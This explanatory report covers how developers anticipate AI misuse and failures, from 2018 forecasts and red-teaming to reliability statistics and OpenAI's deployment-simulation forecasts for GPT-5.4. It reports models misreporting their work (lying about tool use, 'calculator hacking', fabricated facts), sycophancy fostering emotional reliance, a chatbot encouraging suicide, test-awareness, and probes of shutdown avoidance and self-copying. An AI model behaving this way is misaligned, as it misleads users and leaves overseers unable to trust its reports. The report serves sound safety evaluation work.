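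OpenAI also misjudged one of the abuses it had expected. People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text its models could produce. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. This view may also be wrong, because in the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines, OpenAI rated the impact of the long articles above that of the short comments.

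OpenAI did not foresee its own use of GPT-3. At first, it thought of the model as an internal research project rather than a product, and it removed less of the toxic text from the training data than it otherwise might have.

### The 2018 forecasts

The best-known attempt to predict the misuse of AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and described 19 scenarios covering attacks on computers, physical attacks and threats to politics.

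Brundage and colleagues used general properties of AI to work out how it would affect the cost of an attack. For example, writing a good "spear phishing" message, a fraudulent message tailored to one person, takes skilled work because the attacker has to research the victim and imitate somebody the victim trusts. If software does the research and writing, more people can carry out attacks, each attacker can send more messages, and it becomes worthwhile to target people with less money. They added that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language.

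Several of the scenarios resemble later cases.

| Scenario in 2018 | Later case |
|---|---|
| Chatbots win people's trust through longer conversations | Date Bait's chatbot receptionist, reported in February 2026 |
| Software finds and exploits weaknesses in other software | An exploit for an unknown flaw, which Google believes an attacker developed with AI, announced in May 2026 |
| AI takes over more of the work of hacking | GTG-1002's use of Claude Code, detected in September 2025 |
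| Fabricated video shows politicians saying things they never said | A fake video of the US congressman Rob Wittman before the 2024 election |

Date Bait also confirmed the prediction about language, since its staff used ChatGPT to write to Indonesian victims. This is better evidence of foresight than a lucky guess in a long list of predictions, because Brundage and colleagues had explained why it would happen.

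Other scenarios have not come true, as far as is publicly known, such as one in which a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and explodes beside her. The scenarios also omit sexual images of private individuals, which later became one of the best-documented abuses of image models. Brundage and colleagues foresaw realistic fake videos of state leaders, but the deepfake model variants that Hawkins found mostly targeted women, including some who were not famous.

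The forecasts are hard to score. Brundage and colleagues attached no probabilities to their scenarios, said the list was not definitive and expected people to invent others. A long enough list of plausible crimes will always contain some that happen. The accuracy of the timing is also hard to judge. The cases in the table all came after the five-year period ended, but OpenAI's threat reports only began in February 2024, so earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented AI-based attack when they wrote, and noted that investigators might struggle to distinguish one from human work or simple automation.

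### Was companionship foreseen?

The 2018 forecasts covered only deliberate attacks, so emotional attachment to a chatbot was outside their scope, though people had already seen it happen. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a typed sentence into a reply, often a question like one a therapist might ask. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was also disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could provide therapy.

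One of the worst possible harms was also visible before ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, in a test, a chatbot built with GPT-3 encouraged a hypothetical suicidal patient to kill themselves. Anyone who knew of that test had reason to check how later models answered people in distress.

ELIZA showed that people would confide in a machine, but not how many would. That number depends on things a laboratory demonstration can't measure, such as the price of the system, how well it talks and whether people already have it open for work.

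The harm is even harder to predict because it can develop slowly. A tester in 2022 could have immediately recognised an answer encouraging suicide as dangerous, but one conversation would not have revealed an attachment that takes weeks to form. But OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance by the time of the GPT-4o update, so a failure to foresee this kind of harm cannot explain that update.

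### Methods for looking ahead

The most common method is red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the adversarial testing done after training. Paul Röttger, one of the testers, said in *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023) that it was "very difficult to predict how these models will be used". A red-teamer can show that a model will help with a particular fraud, but not how many people will attempt it.

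Scenario work, such as the 2018 forecasts, can suggest what red-teamers should try. Several newer tools use language models to produce such suggestions with less effort. *RiskLens* (2026) describes three of them. AHA! generates examples of how a planned system could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Farsight takes the instructions a developer has written for a model, finds reports of past incidents involving similar text, and suggests uses, affected people and harms for the developer to edit. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how closely the systems involved resemble the new product, including in how people use them.

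Such tools probably help a small team that would otherwise consider only the obvious risks. But a tool that retrieves past incidents will find nothing for a use that has no recorded incidents. Tests of the tools also rely on known harms. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) uses impacts described in news media to assess what language models generate. If a model lists a harm already in the news, it may be reproducing it from its training data instead of predicting it.

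Some methods leave out misuse by design. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares how well a planned system would need to perform with how well it realistically could. This could reveal that a tool for diagnosing rashes would make too many mistakes. But an abusive partner could misuse a location tracker even if it were perfectly accurate, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis is not meant to capture such harms.

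Forecasting panels could give numerical predictions instead of lists of possible uses. So far, the best-known forecasts have been about AI's capabilities rather than its uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on a set of competition mathematics problems, and that experts underestimated it even more. A panel could also forecast what share of ChatGPT messages will be about relationships in a year's time, and the forecast could be checked against OpenAI's published usage data. Questions like this would test whether anyone can predict how people will use AI.

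User research is the only one of these methods that observes real use. OpenAI first released GPT-3 to a limited group of users in a private beta, and it tested long texts with a small number of customers before allowing them more widely. But small trials miss rare uses. If signs of suicidal intent were as common as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a trial with 1,000 people would include only one or two people who showed them in a typical week, too few to measure how often the model answers badly. Early testers may also be developers or enthusiasts with unusual interests, and a trial of a few weeks will not show uses that people discover only after a year.

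### Comparing predictions with events

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms reported in the news. The risks described by developers come from model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, and those described by researchers come from a repository at MIT. The harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. The table shows the share of each source that falls into each of four categories.

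| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, which depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The gap for developers on malicious use is large enough to take seriously. The gap between 17% and 22% for researchers is much weaker evidence, because a list of risks is not a forecast of how often each will occur. If a researcher named ten dangers once each, each would make up 10% of her list, even if she expected one to cause nearly all the harm.

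The sources also cover different systems and periods. Most of the models on Hugging Face work with language, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. Many incidents happened before the developers wrote their model cards. News reports are more likely to cover a fraud with a clear victim than someone's gradual dependence on a chatbot, so the 2% for overreliance may be too low, and researchers may have been right to give it more attention than the news did.

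Most developers in the sample made no prediction. Of about 461,000 model cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and around 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Only about 2% of all cards named a risk.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that could matter to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched these disclosures to 1,901 later incidents, using 24 types of risk. In 45% of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand.

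Companies had disclosed the type of risk before 62% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but before only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year to see what would happen if the kind of harm made no difference. This gave baselines of 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society, so companies had disclosed the risk of system failures only slightly more often than the baseline, and the risk of harms to society far less often.

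Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and 41% for Meta. This may be partly because a driver-assistance system has one main use and an obvious way to fail, while people use a search engine or social network for almost anything.

These figures measure what companies told investors, which may be less than the companies knew. A company has little reason to warn investors about a harm that costs it nothing. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A match does not require much foresight, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general.

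In 68% of incidents in 2022, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 26%. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm, or they may only be listing more risks. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a precedent for the second possibility. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became a weaker guide to later breaches.

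### Why prediction is hard

People discover uses by trying things, and they copy each other. Anthropic could have guessed that one programmer would connect Claude Code to an oven, but how many people do the same depends on whether the first one posts about it, how easy it is to copy and what else is available. Criminals also change their methods in response to safeguards, so a correct prediction can become wrong once the developer acts on it.

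A model can also become more capable after release without any change to its parameters. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed additions such as web browsers, better prompts and programs that let a model work in steps, as well as cheap further training. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. The review predates agents such as Cowork, which show more clearly what tools can add.

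The number of possible tool combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With 20 tools, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations would be harmless or useless, but a tester has to know which ones to ignore. For example, an email tool and a payment tool might each pass a safety test, but a model with access to both could pay a fraudulent invoice that arrives by email. Often a different company connects the tools, so the model's developer may not know the combination exists.

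### Learning by releasing

OpenAI responds to this uncertainty with iterative deployment, releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI, so it treated even weak systems with great caution and initially held back GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in case people misused it. It now expects more continuous progress, in which it can apply lessons from each system to the next and society has time to adapt. In this view, withholding a system also delays what the developer could learn from it.

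The record supports part of this argument. Without real users, OpenAI might have kept its limits on text length and continued to focus on the risk of influence operations. None of the methods for anticipating uses would have produced a reliable estimate of how many people would use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medicines.

But iterative deployment does not explain why a developer would release a system without testing for harms that people had already identified. Somebody testing GPT-3 had already found that a chatbot might encourage suicide, so OpenAI did not need millions of users to discover this. OpenAI also admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse when it had no clear policy on them. These look like failures of priority rather than foresight. The distinction can also matter legally, because some rules cover misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable".

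A defender of OpenAI could reply that this judgement benefits from hindsight. The MIT repository contained 967 risks when Rao and colleagues used it, and has since grown to 1,725. No company can investigate all of them equally, and after an accident it is easy to find the one entry that matches it. This defence is fair when a harm was one vague possibility among hundreds, but much weaker when testers have already observed the harm, the consequences could be fatal and a basic test would take a few days to write.

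The other objection is that users and bystanders are harmed while the developer learns. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had often failed to disclose the risk of fraud, typically when someone else misused their system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose money, but the platform may lose very little. When a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases. A company could still have learned from the incident and fixed the problem without telling investors, but outsiders can't check this.

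OpenAI says it tries to reduce risks before they cause harm, and may restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or controlled settings. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* also recommends documenting known weaknesses, because prevention cannot always eliminate unintended harm. Releasing in stages is a good compromise when a mistake is reversible and the developer measures the right thing at each stage. The pilot of long texts met both conditions. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not meet the second, because it mainly measured whether people liked the answers. Releasing in stages gives less protection with open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them.

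## What can a pre-release test say about uses that did not exist when it was run?

Even a careful developer will fail to predict some uses. Its tests might still cover them indirectly, if the failure rate in the tested strata is a good guide to the rate elsewhere. Suppose a new stratum takes a share w of use after release and fails at rate r, while the old strata keep their proportions to one another. The overall failure rate becomes

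R = (1 − w)·R_old + w·r

The test measured R_old, the failure rate on the old uses, and the developer may later find out w, the new stratum's share of use. But if the test never sampled the new stratum, r, the failure rate there, could be anything from 0 to 1, because a model that always fails there could have produced the same test results as one that never does. In the invented example of an assistant for questions, writing and coding, R_old was 1.4 per 100,000 and the new stratum took 5% of use. The test results are therefore consistent with an overall failure rate, R, anywhere from 1.33 to about 5,001 per 100,000.

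This range is much narrower if there is a reason from outside the test to limit r. If r is at most 1 in 100, the new stratum must stay below 0.1% of use to add no more than 1 failure per 100,000 uses. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a new use could reach 2.6 million messages a day before it exceeded that share.

The failure rate in the new stratum, r, may be higher than the worst rate in the old strata, because failure rates can differ a great deal even between similar tasks. GPT-4o's error rate on one set of reading-comprehension questions was about five times its rate on another.

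### No failures in n trials

When testers find no failures, they can still only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300,000 test conversations without a failure give an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000.

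Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a medicine's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. Suppose a trial of 1,500 people finds no cases of liver damage. The upper limit on the rate of liver damage is then 1 in 500 for people like those in the trial. If only 150 of them were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 50. If the trial enrolled no pregnant women, it sets no limit for them.

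The same is true of the 300,000 conversations. They put an upper limit on the failure rate for the mix of uses from which the tester drew them. If 3,000 were about medicines, the limit for medicines is a looser 1 in 1,000, and the test sets no limit for an agent that controls an oven. Running 30 million conversations of the same kinds would make the first two limits a hundred times tighter but still set none for the oven. Replaying recorded traffic gives the tester a realistic mix of uses, but only of those that existed when the traffic was recorded.

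### Estimating unseen uses

The unseen mass is the share of current use that falls into categories absent from a sample. *Just Wing It* (2024) describes how to estimate it by dividing the number of categories that appear exactly once by the sample size. If an assessor sorts 100,000 conversations into categories and 400 of those categories appear once, the unseen mass is about 0.4%. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, and statisticians also attribute it to Alan Turing.

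This works because removing one conversation from the sample leaves its category missing from the other 99,999 only if that category appeared once. Repeating the check for every conversation finds 400 such cases in 100,000, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next conversation will belong to a category not yet seen. If the unseen categories fail less than once in 400 uses on average, they add less than 1 failure per 100,000 to R.

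A related formula predicts how many new categories a further sample will contain. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer from a method that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

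118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ... − 12 + 6 = 75

In general, if φ₁ categories appeared once, φ₂ twice and so on, and the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new categories is

U = t·φ₁ − t²·φ₂ + t³·φ₃ − ...

Suppose 400 categories appeared once in the sample of 100,000 conversations, 150 appeared twice and 80 appeared three times. Another 10,000 conversations (t = 0.1) should then contain about 39 new categories (40 − 1.5 + 0.08).

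The formula becomes unusable when t is much above 1, because the later terms grow very quickly. Orlitsky and colleagues smooth out these terms and can predict further ahead, but only up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. They also prove that no method can do much better for every possible distribution. For a sample of 100,000 conversations, the natural logarithm is about 11.5, but forecasting to a billion conversations means a t of 10,000. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows how to forecast further by assuming that the frequencies of rare categories follow a power law. That assumption may hold for chatbot use, but an assessor would have to check it.

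Both estimates also depend on how the assessor draws the categories. If every conversation had its own category, each category would appear once and the estimated unseen mass would be 100%. A fixed catalogue, like the list of occupational tasks behind Anthropic's Economic Index, can bring the estimate close to zero.

Another problem is that messages from the same conversation are not independent. If one person sends twenty messages about controlling an oven, a count of messages will make this use look well established. Eriksson describes the same problem with butterflies, which a collector tends to find in clusters, and treats each day's catch as the independent unit instead of each butterfly. For chatbots, an assessor could count conversations or users instead of messages.

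### When the mix itself moves

Corbet's 75 species were rare butterflies that already lived where he set his traps. The estimate couldn't include a species that reached Malaya after he left, because the method assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. Similarly, a use that nobody can carry out yet has no share of traffic, so it can't add to the number of categories seen once. Before Anthropic released Cowork, an assessor could have estimated correctly that 0.4% of Claude's chat traffic fell into unseen categories, but that estimate would not have shown how many people would soon let Claude reorganise their files.

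*STADS* (2018) applies methods from ecology to software testing and includes an example of a forecast that failed. It forecasts how much of the code in an image-processing library would be reached by AFL, a fuzzer, which is a program that looks for faults in other software by feeding it many generated inputs. Eight of eleven forecasts were within one percentage point of the result. But after ten minutes, when AFL had reached 70.5% of the code, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, and AFL reached 83.3%.

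The forecast missed this jump because AFL changes its sampling in response to what it finds. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and tries variations on it. Similarly, when people hear that a new use of an AI system works, they copy it and adapt it to their own problems. In fuzzing, the effect on the forecast fades because discoveries become rarer as the test goes on. The use of AI systems is less likely to settle while developers keep adding tools.

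### Testing for a different mix

Software engineers have dealt with changing use for decades. They call the mix of ways a system is used its operational profile. In Musa's (1999) example of a call-forwarding service, one kind of voice call makes up 18% of the profile. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, points out that the profile changes when a system gains new services or its users change their behaviour, and looks for a way to recertify the software without repeating every test.

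Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much a clean test result weakens when use changes. They have in mind the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers put the one at Sizewell B, a British power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000. The usual calculation assumes that each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo drop this assumption. If class i passed all of its nᵢ tests and makes up a share pᵢ of real demands, the 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate is roughly

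3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

When each class has the same share of use as of tests, every ratio equals 1 divided by the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the rule of three. Otherwise, the limit depends on the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

In one example, a system passes all 3,000 tests, which are spread over five classes of demand. This gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Only six of the tests come from the rarest class. The table shows what the limit becomes if ten percentage points of use shift to whichever class would raise it most.

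| Tests passed | Upper limit after the shift, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The original 3,000 | 40.1 |
| 300 more for the rarest class | 2.2 |
| 300 more for each of the five classes | 1.0 |

By running 10% more tests, the engineers could avoid nearly all of the fortyfold increase. This is a good reason to test uses that hardly anyone has taken up yet far more than their current share would justify. An AI developer that heard of one person connecting an agent to an oven could run several hundred tests on household appliances, and would then have some evidence if the use spread.

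The number of tests needed rises quickly for rarer failures. If an assessor knows only that no class will exceed 10% of use, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 300 tests without a failure for each class. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 30,000 for each, so a system with 1,000 classes of use would need 30 million tests.

Extra tests also can't help with a class of demands that nobody has thought of. Bishop and Povyakalo's method has to allow for every demand in an untested class failing, so the class adds its whole share of use to the limit. This is the same as setting r to 1 in the formula for a new stratum.

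Some of the method's other assumptions suit reactors better than chatbots. A reactor's protection system resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and it is easy to see whether the reactor shut down. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, and the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental health answers for OpenAI often disagreed with each other. The method also requires every test to pass. If one fails, the engineers correct the software and start again.

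Recent work adapts operational profiles to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises benchmarks because their scores summarise one set of questions without modelling how they arose. *More Agents, More Reliable?* allows for uncertainty about the usage shares, which matters when the usage log is short. These methods give a more realistic error margin for groups that the assessor has defined, but they do not give a failure rate for a group that is missing from the list.

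*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) offers an older idea that comes closer to covering unimagined uses. It describes the use of a program in terms of which parts of its code run, instead of what users want. Suppose a program has two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of their inputs down the first branch and users later split evenly between the two, the upper bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If the testers had split their inputs evenly, which Bishop calls "fair" testing, no later change in the split could have raised the bound. A new use of an unchanged program can only run code that already exists, so a fair test would cover it even if nobody had foreseen it.

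Bishop doubts that engineers can make a perfectly fair test for most real programs, because of loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on each other. The idea hardly applies to a language model, because a request for a sonnet and a request for a ransom note run through much the same code and differ in the numbers that pass through it. His theory also assumes that each fault sits in a single segment of code, but a language model's tendency to flatter people isn't located in any one segment.

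### Rare failures at larger scale

A test can also miss failures because it is small. If one query in a million produces a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly find nothing, but a billion queries after release will produce about a thousand harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this problem that works fairly well when the kinds of query stay the same.

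Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. If a tester sends a query 1,000 times and gets three harmful answers, the query's "elicitation probability" is about 0.3%. Most queries have very low probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

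To check the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst-case probability for a set of 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still learn a lot from such a forecast.

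The small and large query sets came from the same source, so this is evidence about more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study changes in the kinds of query, and that people may use models in new settings as the models become more capable. Their method can improve the estimate of R_old for rare failures, but the r of a new stratum remains unknown.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts risks for "unseen queries", but these were almost certainly all rewordings of questions that were also in the test set. The study used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, and randomly put 30% of the 7,725 versions in the test set and 70% in a simulated deployment, so all 309 questions almost certainly had at least one version in the test set. Keeping whole topics out of the test set would have shown more about how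 well the forecasts hold for new uses.

### Claims meant to hold for any use

Developers don't need to know the mix of uses if they can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that can't design a working pathogen can't do so for any user or through any product, so for that failure r is zero in every stratum and w doesn't matter. Logically, this is the best answer to unforeseen use, and it suits harms that need rare expertise.

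When a test finds no sign of an ability, in practice this shows only that the testers did not manage to bring it out. Further training may still bring it out, as happened with gpt-oss, and new tools may too. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore has to specify which tools and further training it covers, and a new use that brings a new tool may fall outside it. Such claims also get harder to make as models become more capable.

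Many harms do not require a rare ability. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o needed only to write fluently to validate people's impulses, and every useful chatbot can do that.

If testers could find the worst inputs, they would have an upper limit on r even for new uses, since no use can have a higher failure rate than the worst possible one. But Jones and colleagues explain that searches for these inputs can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them. They can also miss real dangers by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at one that is bad but not the worst. For instance, a search through chat messages would not find a harmful instruction hidden in a file that an agent later opens.

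Even a successful search may not help much. For many kinds of failure, testers already know that some input will make a model fail nearly every time, so the upper limit on r stays close to 1, about where it was before the search. Worst-case tests are more useful when the result is reassuring, as it was for OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, although that result covers only the attacks known at the time.

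Assessors can also test behaviour that should be the same in every use. For example, a model should never claim to have run a search it did not run, whether the user is planning a holiday or reviewing a contract. If the failure rate is similar across many very different kinds of use, assessors have some reason to expect a similar rate in a new one.

Jones and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of regularity. They had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, which made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities. They gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a single model wrote all the instructions, so the roles may be less varied than real ones. They also caution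 that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

The rule of three applies to strata as well as to conversations. If a behaviour holds in 300 strata chosen at random, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of the strata in the group they came from. But a new stratum is not a random choice from that group. It usually appears because something has changed, such as the tools, the length of conversations or the amount of supervision, and that change may be what breaks the behaviour. ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal users, for example, broke down in long conversations. Testers would therefore do better to vary these conditions than to keep adding topics.

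### Results that expire

A developer can also accept that its test results will go out of date and state in advance when they will no longer apply. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, with 300 extra tests for each class, the original limit holds as long as no class gains more than ten percentage points of use. For an AI system, the developer could use this condition and add that the result no longer applies if untested uses exceed 0.1% of the total, or if the model gains a tool that was not part of the test.

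Conditions about the product are easy to check, because the developer knows when it adds a tool, extends the model's memory or launches something like Cowork. A condition about untested uses is much harder to check, because someone has to measure the share of use that falls into a category that may not have a name yet.

The result can also stop being valid long before anyone notices. Suppose a developer reviews its usage mix every three months, and at one review a new use makes up just under 0.1% of all uses. If that share doubles every month, it will be almost 0.8% by the next review. If the new use fails 1 time in 100, it will then add nearly 8 failures per 100,000 uses, when the developer had allowed for only 1. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, and releasing the system to fewer people at first would reduce the number of failures in the meantime.

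A small share can also include serious harm, so the 0.1% limit would suit invented quotations better than help with a suicide. For the most serious failures, the developer might have to set the limit at the first confirmed case. With an open-weight model, expiry conditions based on use have little effect, because the developer cannot measure the mix of uses or recall the copies.

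## How well does past traffic predict the behaviour of the next model?

OpenAI can check how quickly safety results go out of date by using deployment simulation, in which a new model answers conversations that people had with an earlier one. The share of bad answers is used as a forecast for the new model. Williams and colleagues made these forecasts for several ChatGPT models and compared them with what happened after release. Any change in how people used ChatGPT between the two sets of conversations should cause an error in the forecast, though errors can also have other causes.

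### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 five messages about a dispute with a landlord. The researchers pick one message at random, perhaps the third, and delete everything after it. GPT-5.4, which is not yet public, then writes the next reply. The researchers repeat this for a large random sample of conversations.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known categories and write instructions for a grader, a model that decides whether a reply belongs in a category. They then freeze these instructions and count the replies that the grader flags. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast for that category is 20 per 100,000. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They keep the instructions unchanged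 because a stricter grader could make the model seem to have got worse.

The method has an advantage over handwritten tests, which models often recognise and may answer differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

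In the simulation, the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model flattered people slightly more in every reply, the simulation might detect the flattery but not how users responded to it. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. This result is reassuring about failures that show up in a single reply, but not about attachment that builds up over weeks.

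### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

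In the best-known result, the simulation was tested on disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, and it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54% of them.

These percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, and only four of the 13 came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. In three of the older test's six misses, it made no prediction because every model had a perfect score on extremism. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the older test in 7 out of 10, which is a much smaller gap. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

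The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

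The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance, but the rate rose about 2.5-fold.

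In five categories, including three in the table, the forecast was at least double GPT-5.2's real rate or less than half of it. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in three of the five and in the opposite direction in two. A forecast of a large change would therefore have given a developer good reason to investigate, but not to assume that the change would happen.

### Comparison with assuming no change

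The simplest forecast is that the next model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than this forecast, but it was not.

They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a rate p, and the grader then flags K out of N real replies, the score is

−[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

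Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The data therefore did not support the hypothesis that the simulation was better (p = 0.66).

This scoring rule gives more weight to common failures, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was 2.5 times too low, hurt the simulation's score more than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out, but it would have done much worse without its success at forecasting lies about tools. Twenty categories from one release are too few to show which forecast is generally better.

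The registered analysis also contained a transcription error, which put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268 and made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Before the correction, the simulation did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Williams and colleagues published the results from before and after their corrections, which makes the null result more credible.

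The simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because assuming no change works well when little changes. But a developer most needs a forecast when a new model behaves differently from the old one, so the result for the larger changes matters more than the overall average.

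Across three releases, predicted and actual failure rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, some failures are always much more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation.

### New failures in old conversations

The audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the list. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, without anyone having to think of it in advance. The behaviour was quite common, so they describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

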